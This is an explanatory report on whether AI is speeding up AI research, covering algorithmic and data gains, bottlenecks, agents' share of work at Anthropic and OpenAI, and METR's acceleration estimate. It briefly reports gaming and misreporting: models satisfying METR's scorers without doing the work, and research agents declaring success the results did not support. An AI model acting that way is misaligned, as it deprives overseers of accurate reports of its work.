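Gundlach and colleagues found much larger gains when they compared models of different sizes. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. If that trend is extended to the training budgets of 2023, an early form of the Transformer is 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data multiplies efficiency by another 3.7 at that scale. These two changes supply about ten of the nearly twelve doublings in the total gain the researchers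 can account for, which is 3,360-fold. With a very small training budget, the total gain over the period might be only about 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold improvement they give for hardware over ten years.

If most gains are of this kind, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips will soon stop benefiting from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If training compute is fixed at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory has more compute.

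Improvements that help most at large scale are hard to discover with small experiments. A design that would be much better at full scale may look only slightly better in a small test, or even worse, and researchers may discard it. Running smaller tests is therefore less likely to get AI researchers around a shortage of chips.

The finding also affects the estimate of the loop's strength. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of models that share one modern design and differ only in training compute, which increases with each model. The models' efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs but does not rise when compared with ordinary Transformers. Some of the measured growth in efficiency may therefore be a by-product of growing compute and would end if compute stopped growing.

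The study's largest models had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so its figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. Those figures are also sensitive to how steeply LSTMs improve with size. The study leaves out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the main finding but explain it differently. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for anything else. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips, or an AI system told to improve itself on fixed compute, would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic groups already do. On this explanation, past gains at small scale are a poor guide to what a determined search would find. Nobody has done such a search, so it is not known whether it would find large gains.

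Training runs also lengthen what Ord calls the generation time. Chan and colleagues say these runs can currently take three months or more. A laboratory can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same capability with less training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

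### Data

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement left after subtracting the effect of more compute. That includes gains from better training data, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data account for a large part of this improvement. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training set-up. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which are more plentiful and closer to the tasks used to test models.

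If Millidge is right, AI that is very good at designing algorithms might still have to wait for data. He describes AI companies paying doctors and other experts to write questions and model answers, and building detailed copies of websites where models can practise. He doubts that covering human skills one by one in this way would suddenly lead to superintelligence. He says he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes testing his view by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

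Patel and Han (2026) ran a small version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new dataset helped old designs too.

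Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute most progress to a change of architecture, but the two studies cover different things. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the biggest change of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data. Patel and Han also used less than a thousandth of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues assume for leading models in 2023, and they warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They think the main value of better designs was to make very large training runs possible.

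Most of the datasets they compared are selections from the same stock of web pages, and better selection must eventually reach a limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Data generated by models can make up some of the shortfall in mathematics and programming, but in biology, testing an idea may take a slow and costly laboratory experiment.

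Improving data may also be easier to automate than inventing new designs. Patel and Han quote the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that many past improvements in datasets are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying different selections and measuring the results. AI systems could also help build practice environments. A shortage of data would therefore probably slow the loop least in AI research, where a program can measure most results, and slow it most in fields that depend on evidence from the physical world.

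### Human judgement

Even if AI does most research tasks, the tasks left to people can limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days of that work instantly. The project now takes ten days, and making AI faster does not shorten it. If AI then learns to do half of the remaining work, the project takes five days. At this point the range of tasks AI can do matters much more than its speed. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) treats AI's effect on a research field as depending on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the rest.

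*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models technological progress as having two separate effects. It lets the same chips do more AI research, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Research tasks in the model are complements, so a laboratory cannot replace human judgement by running more copies of an AI that lacks it. How long people remain a bottleneck therefore depends on how quickly AI learns their tasks. Davidson and colleagues' simulation of explosive growth also suggests this.

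People most often name "taste", the ability to choose problems and approaches worth pursuing, as the hardest task for AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another in which AI systems were weak at both judging ideas and carrying them out. They also report that in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This suggests that AI can learn research judgement to some degree. But choosing a good next step within a project is easier to test, and perhaps easier to learn, than choosing a project that will prove important years later. Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate.

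### When the easy improvements run out

AI agents may also run out of improvements they can find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot picking apples. Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach only the lowest 40. It is cheaper than a person and picks faster at first, but each apple it takes leaves fewer within reach. However long it works, 60 apples remain. A person can reach all of those, but picks more slowly.

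In this model, an hour of human work removes the same percentage of the remaining apples whether or not the robot has been there, so the robot causes a one-time drop in the number of apples without changing the later pace of human work. Each new generation of AI would therefore bring a burst of progress, followed by a return to the old pace. Most other models of AI research predict a lasting speedup. They represent all knowledge by a single number, so a shallow improvement counts as much as a deep one of the same size.

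Some evidence supports the apple-picking pattern. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes between May 2024 and early 2026. One human contribution, a training method called Muon, reduced the time by 21 per cent, and large AI projects have since adopted it. Two contributions made with AI reduced it by about 1 per cent each, mostly by using computing operations more efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues describe a later METR experiment on the same task. The result comes from a single run, in which an agent found cheap improvements at first but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

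Agents can still make worthwhile improvements. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his own small training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training roughly 11 per cent faster. Karpathy had found none of them himself. In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could improve leading algorithms by as much as a professional could in about a week, though another passage of their article says about a month. Running the agent again would not produce the same amount of progress again.

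However, the limit rises as models improve, and Cunningham and Shetty do not rule out a self-sustaining loop. Suppose a new model can handle tasks twice as long as its predecessor could. If the extra improvements it finds let the next model more than double that length, the process speeds up without human help. This requires many undiscovered improvements just beyond the reach of each generation. Human discoveries can also open up new easy improvements for agents, an effect that Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out.

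Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about diminishing returns in general. They cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, where any value above one means fully automated research would accelerate. If such returns lasted and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But the estimates describe research by people, who can find harder improvements as well as easy ones. They therefore apply to AI that can do everything human researchers do, and are a poor guide to agents that can find only the easier improvements.

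### Growth spurts

In the earlier example, AI improves only one of two processes that each use half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues write the relationship between the parts and the whole as:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is the efficiency of the whole, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Each fraction is the input needed per unit of output, so the total input is the sum of the inputs to the two processes. Suppose each process needs 50 units at the start. If AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, the input it needs falls to 0.5 units and the total falls from 100 to 50.5. The efficiency of the whole rises by a factor of only 1.98.

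| Gain in the process that AI improves | Total cost | Gain in overall efficiency | Effect of a further 1 per cent gain in that process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 1 | 0.5 per cent |
| 10 times | 55 | 1.82 times | 0.09 per cent |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 1.98 times | 0.01 per cent |
| 1,000 times | 50.05 | 2.00 times | 0.001 per cent |

The last column shows how the loop weakens. At first, a 1% gain in the improving process produces a 0.5% gain in the whole. After the process has improved a hundredfold, another 1% gain adds only about 0.01% to the whole, so the next model benefits little. Progress may meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while, but then it slows down, even though AI is as good as ever at its part of the work.

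The size of the spurt depends on the share of compute used by the process that AI improves. If that share is 99 per cent, overall efficiency can rise almost a hundredfold before the remaining 1 per cent limits further gains. The spurt can also resume if AI becomes useful for the slower process. But a year of unusually fast progress is weak evidence of a lasting change if most of the gains come from a few easily tested parts, where AI is likely to help most.

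### Narrow acceleration

Better algorithms may keep raising the narrow skills that AI research needs while adding less and less to broad capabilities, such as learning an unfamiliar job. For example, in a loop with a total elasticity of 1.2, three successive tenfold gains in efficiency take about 1.7, 1.1 and 0.7 years. If those gains add 10, 5 and 2.5 points to some measure of broad capability, that measure rises by about 6 points a year, then 4.7, then 3.7, so broad progress slows even though algorithmic progress keeps speeding up.

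Change would be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues imagine solutions to old problems in mathematics and advances in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, alongside slow progress in messier fields. Software could change very quickly while hospitals, building sites and public offices changed slowly. Economic statistics might show little sign of what was happening at the AI companies. Chan and colleagues think such a period would give society more time to respond, but they count cybersecurity among the fields where AI might become superhuman early, so even a narrow acceleration would carry risks.

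Even an AI that only optimises benchmarks could find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. Cunningham and colleagues note that such a discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Missing data would then matter much less, because the models would need less of it.

### Power, capital and local opposition

New chips need electricity, buildings and money. A shortage of these would do little to slow the loop if AI researchers can keep improving software on the chips they already have. But if useful experiments need more and more compute, or if better algorithms help only in larger training runs, the loop can go no faster than the construction of data centres and power supplies. Gundlach and colleagues name energy, the semiconductor supply chain and regulation as limits that could slow algorithmic progress in this way.

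Capital may run short as well. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and falling chip prices have offset only part of the cost. If AI investment starts at 1 per cent of a country's output and doubles every year while the economy grows by 3 per cent, it will exceed the country's output within seven years. Cunningham and colleagues call this danger "running out of GDP". Investment can keep growing at that pace only if AI makes the rest of the economy grow much faster too, and a narrow acceleration might not do that.

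Local opposition is already stopping some data centre projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*, which reported that developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the United States after local protests in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years were worth $85 billion. These figures do not show how much computing capacity the industry lost, since a company can often build somewhere else. They also cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling about every seven months, so any effect on the supply of chips has been small so far.

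## How much AI research AI systems now do

How soon a laboratory reaches these limits depends partly on how much of its research AI systems already do. By autumn 2026, agents at Anthropic and OpenAI were writing code and repairing failed experiments under human supervision. They could sometimes run a whole series of experiments alone if a person had set the goal and the measure of success. They were much weaker at deciding what to study. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to count and what to publish.

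### Writing code

AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other stage of AI research. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

The 80 per cent figure is a share of lines in production code. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure may be too low, because Anthropic cannot trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the other lines came from automatic tools rather than people.

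In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that code, the remaining 20 per cent would be 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Engineers with coding agents are unlikely to write more code by hand than before, so much of the remainder is probably code that Claude wrote but that was not counted as its work, or code that other tools generated.

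To find out whether the code works, Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions by difficulty and has another copy of Claude judge them. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Part of the rise may come from something other than better models, such as staff learning which problems to hand over or the judge overlooking the same mistakes as the Claude it is judging.

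Staff disagree about how good the code is. Many thought it worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Claude also reviews proposed changes before they enter the codebase. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which people had missed.

### Running and debugging experiments

Much of the work in an experiment is getting it to run. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days.

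OpenAI's researchers have handed similar work to AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown, so the increase was not due to agents alone.

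By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's running time, so a researcher who keeps four agents running through an eight-hour day adds four, even if three of them produce nothing useful. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The same caution applies to the figure of roughly 30,000 agents working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August.

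In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as AI that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Under this definition, people still choose the tasks and can intervene. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks were shorter than the longest ones the definition covers.

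The intervention rate shows that a researcher usually cannot hand over a task of this length and come back only for the result. It does not measure how much human time the agents save, because an intervention can be a sentence of advice or an hour of repair.

### AutoResearch, an open example

The laboratories do not publish the systems they use for research, but Andrej Karpathy released a small system of this kind, AutoResearch, in March 2026. It automates the kind of tuning that produced his 11 per cent speedup.

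AutoResearch has three main files. One prepares the training text and scores the results, and the agent may not change it. Another contains a small language model, including its network design, training method and settings, and the agent may change anything in it. The last is a page of instructions in plain English, which a person writes. The agent, itself a much larger commercial model, then repeats the following steps:

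1. It reads the code and the earlier results, and edits the training file. It might add a layer to the network or change how fast the model learns.
2. It saves the edit and trains the small model from scratch for five minutes on a single chip.
3. The scoring file tests the trained model on text that it has not seen.
4. If the score is better than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. If not, it goes back to the previous version.
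5. It records the result and starts again, without asking anyone for permission.

The five-minute training limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. The score is the number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the test text. A model that predicts the text well needs fewer bits, so a lower score is better. Because the score is measured per byte, the agent cannot improve it just by changing how the program divides text into pieces. The time limit also means the score reflects both effects of a bigger network, which may learn more from each training step but completes fewer steps.

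The improvements that Karpathy's agent found were mostly ordinary. For example, it noticed that one part of the network lacked a scaling factor and that some settings of the training method were poor. About 680 of its 700 attempts failed, but this hardly mattered, because each failure took little time and the agent did not need to understand it. In a project where each test takes a month, the same success rate would yield about one improvement every three years.

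AI systems have an advantage when research has a clear score, because they can make many attempts instead of relying on judgement. Making many attempts also risks false discoveries. If one useless edit in fifty scores better by luck, 700 attempts will produce about 14 false improvements. Karpathy guarded against this by checking that the changes also helped a larger model.

The loop also misses some improvements. It discards an edit that would help only in combination with another, unless the agent happens to try both together, and it rejects ideas that help only after more than five minutes of training. People chose the goal, the data and the score. The agent improves a separate, small model, so one night's discoveries do not make the agent any better at the next night's work.

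Anthropic's training-code test, in which Claude rewrites a program to run faster, also has a fixed goal and a quick, reliable measurement. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Code that specialists have tuned for months could not be made 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative than the size of any one speedup, since all of them started from the same code.

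### Whole research projects

In a larger experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. This problem also has a score, which is how much of the gap a method closes between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would close half of the gap.

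Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the two people worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many working hours. Anthropic also reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents' high score therefore did not mean they had fully solved the problem, and finding this out required a different test from the one they were optimising for.

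In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research tasks that had no simple score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome, which suggests that the problem was not specific to Claude.

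Two projects are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. Still, the outcome fits the pattern in the laboratories' figures. The agents could do the engineering and complete experiments without help, but they did not produce research that specialists would accept.

For *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra built a chain of six AI agents, each responsible for a stage of research, and made four attempts to produce a machine learning paper. Three failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author.

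Some of the failures were technical. The agents lost track of earlier decisions in long projects and fell back on familiar methods from their training data when the plan called for something else. When an implementation proved difficult, they drifted towards a simpler one that no longer tested the original idea. They also showed poor judgement, designing weak experiments and declaring success when the results plainly did not support it. A program like AutoResearch's scoring file would immediately catch a false claim of success, but no such program exists to check whether an experiment tests what it is supposed to.

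The agents in these attempts used models from 2025. Later models make fewer technical mistakes, but Kirgis and colleagues' result with much newer models suggests that the problems of judgement have lasted longer.

### Choosing what to study

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

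The researchers were at a disadvantage, because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when they chose badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' proposals won only about 20 per cent of the time. If Claude won 64 per cent of the time against weak choices and 20 per cent against strong ones, it would lose more often than it won in ordinary work if researchers chose well more than about a third of the time. The judge also had to guess where Claude's proposals would have led, since nobody carried them out.

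These were decisions within a project whose purpose a person had already set. OpenAI's figures are more relevant to decisions about which projects to start. OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of six phases of AI research (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) to classify the text that its coding agents produced. Between January and August 2026, agents did more work of every kind, with especially clear growth in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total.

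The amount of text is a crude measure of how much of the planning agents do. A decision that commits a thousand chips for a month may take one sentence, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small fraction of the text even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's direct description is better evidence, and in it people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

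Anthropic replies that this matters less than it seems, because breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If agents do that work, each researcher can direct far more of it. The argument is plausible for engineering problems with a clear symptom, such as a crashing job, but weaker where agents produce more ideas and results than people can assess. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff already have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

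### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that covers the whole research process. Its R&D Automation Index rates different kinds of research and engineering work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

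Anjaly Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was at AL5. "Leads" is easy to misread here, because in ordinary English the leader would be the person who sets and supervises the task.

Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The models worked from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* These records may not include quick corrections or conversations in person, and missing those would make Claude seem more independent than it is.

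The sharp boundary between levels can also exaggerate a change. For example, a quarter of a laboratory's work might consist of tasks on which AI needs close direction only because it makes a serious mistake in one of every ten attempts. If the next model makes one in thirty, supervisors may stop watching each step. That work would then move from "collaborates" to "leads", and the index would rise by 25 points after a moderate gain in reliability. Conversely, large improvements within a level can leave the index unchanged.

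METR examined internal evidence during an 11-week study of Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that staff used AI mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. This is compatible with the index, in which close to three quarters of the work is still below the "leads" level. The public cannot fully check METR's finding, because its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

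### Why time horizons no longer measure the best models

METR's time horizon used to be a simpler outside check. METR fits a curve relating a model's success on many tasks to the time a skilled person needs for them. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

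Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a range of 5 to 61 hours for the 12-hour estimate, which METR had first put at about 14.5 hours. The estimate is uncertain because METR can find the point of 50 per cent success only with tasks hard enough for the model to fail. If the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours and a model completes six out of ten of them, its horizon is probably longer than 16 hours, but the test cannot show whether it is 20 hours or 60. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, and it regards any measurement above that as unreliable until it has longer tasks.

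Longer tasks are expensive to make because METR needs to know how long they take skilled people, and a month-long task requires someone to work on it for a month. Models also find ways to satisfy the scorer without doing the work. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes to be illegitimate. Excluding these would lower an apparent success rate of 50 per cent to 42 per cent or less.

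A success rate of one half is also too low for unsupervised research. An agent that has a 50 per cent chance of completing each step of a five-step project finishes the whole project about 3 per cent of the time. With 80 per cent per step, it finishes about a third of the time, but horizons at that reliability are much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. In METR's review of early 2026, the best public models had an 80 per cent horizon of about an hour and a half. This helps explain why agents that can complete a day's work still need someone to check on them during the day.

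### Why a share of code is not a share of progress

AI can write 80 per cent of a team's code and have almost any effect on the speed of its research. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a day, then gets an agent that adds 4,000 lines a day of tests, charts and tidying-up that nobody would otherwise have written. The agent now writes 80 per cent of the code and the team produces five times as many lines, but its original work takes as long as before.

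A second team also writes 1,000 lines a day and lets an agent write 800 of them. If writing code took up a fifth of the team's time and the agent's lines took no time, the team would save 16 per cent of its working day and become about 1.2 times as fast. A third team might use the agent to write a program that cuts the cost of every later experiment to a tenth, which could speed up its research a great deal. All three teams would report the same share of AI-written code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* says that nobody knows how to convert this share into a speedup for engineers, though it considers some versions of the measure worth tracking.

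Some of Claude's work at Anthropic resembles the first team's. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude. The fixes are valuable, but they did not put any of Anthropic's planned work four years ahead of schedule.

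Even a reliable figure for engineers' speed would not show how much that speed contributed to better models. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's June report does not separate the gains due to AI assistance from those due to more computing power, more data and human-led research.

### Why self-reported uplift misleads

When people estimate how much faster they work with AI, they can take quality and usefulness into account, which seems to avoid these problems. But they have to judge how long the same work would have taken without AI. In 2025, METR tested how well they do this.

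*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, reports an experiment with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster.

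When using AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. This may have felt easier even though it took longer. The slowdown is no longer a good guide to AI's effect, because the tools were those of early 2025 and the programmers knew their projects exceptionally well. The mismatch between the programmers' impressions and the measurements still matters, and later surveys have the same problem.

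Better tools made the experiment harder to repeat. When METR began a larger trial in late 2025, many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the results probably understated its benefit. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial seemed to take 18 per cent less time with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger and decided to change the design.

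It has since relied partly on surveys, including the one in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate of the gain with Claude Mythos Preview was about fourfold. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

The gap between the two surveys may reflect a real difference. Anthropic's staff had a stronger model, ample access to it and unusual skill in using it, but they also work for the company that makes it. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and cited its own research on how badly people judge their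 productivity.

In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, users of its most capable internal model reported a speedup of about 12-fold by October 2026, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into answering and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be roughly right, since a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day and a half must still wait for the chips to run it.

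## Whether progress has sped up, and forecasts of a transition

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is the best public evidence that AI has changed the pace of AI research. It covers a single company, and outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind it. An index of the whole industry showed roughly steady growth over much of the same period. Forecasters disagree about whether and when a transition will come, partly because they disagree about whether a speedup like this one will lead to further speedups.

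### What METR measured

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR's summary, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter thezvi, lists the data as benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of which employees made which advances. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

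The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

The confidence interval covers chance variation in the scores but not the choice of method. METR's other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Drawing also on evidence that Anthropic redacted, METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

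The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

Anthropic's estimates of the speedup from AI had been approaching a factor of two for some months. Its public risk report in August described a considerable speedup, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97,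 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

| Estimate | What it covers | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public risk report, August 2026 | Research at Anthropic | Less than 2 |
| METR, from the private version of that report | One leading indicator | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, system card of Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Progress at Anthropic | At least 1.5 |
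| Anthropic, system card of Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 |
| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic's models, with the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| METR, November 2026 | Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The difference between "less than 2" in August and "around 2" in November is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. Anthropic had not claimed a doubling before METR's report, but its published figures already suggested a substantial acceleration.

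### Growth in compute and acceleration in compute

METR said it was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more and more computing power throughout the period, but steady growth in compute produces steady growth in scores rather than an acceleration.

If a company quadruples its training compute every year, it gains about nine ECI points a year, based on Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 4.5 points per doubling. The gain stays the same even though each year's increase in compute costs far more than the last. Compute would raise the yearly gain only if it grew by more than a factor of four a year. METR examined the growth rate of compute and found that it had not risen.

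METR's finding does not rule out that other uses of compute contributed to the acceleration. Chips also run experiments and AI agents, and using more chips for either could speed up the search for better algorithms. If an agent finds an improvement, that is partly due to the agent's ability and partly due to the chips that let Anthropic run thousands of copies of it. The finding therefore does not show that the acceleration would continue with a fixed supply of chips, as a self-sustaining software loop would require.

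### Why METR credits AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. METR calls the 80 per cent figure substantially uncertain, and it applies to October 2026, not to the whole preceding year. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

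Some of the argument is by elimination. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints statements that METR's full analysis estimated how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and algorithmic progress. With compute ruled out, better data or better algorithms must explain the rest. This does not show who or what found these improvements. New staff, a lucky discovery or a new training method could also have sped up the work.

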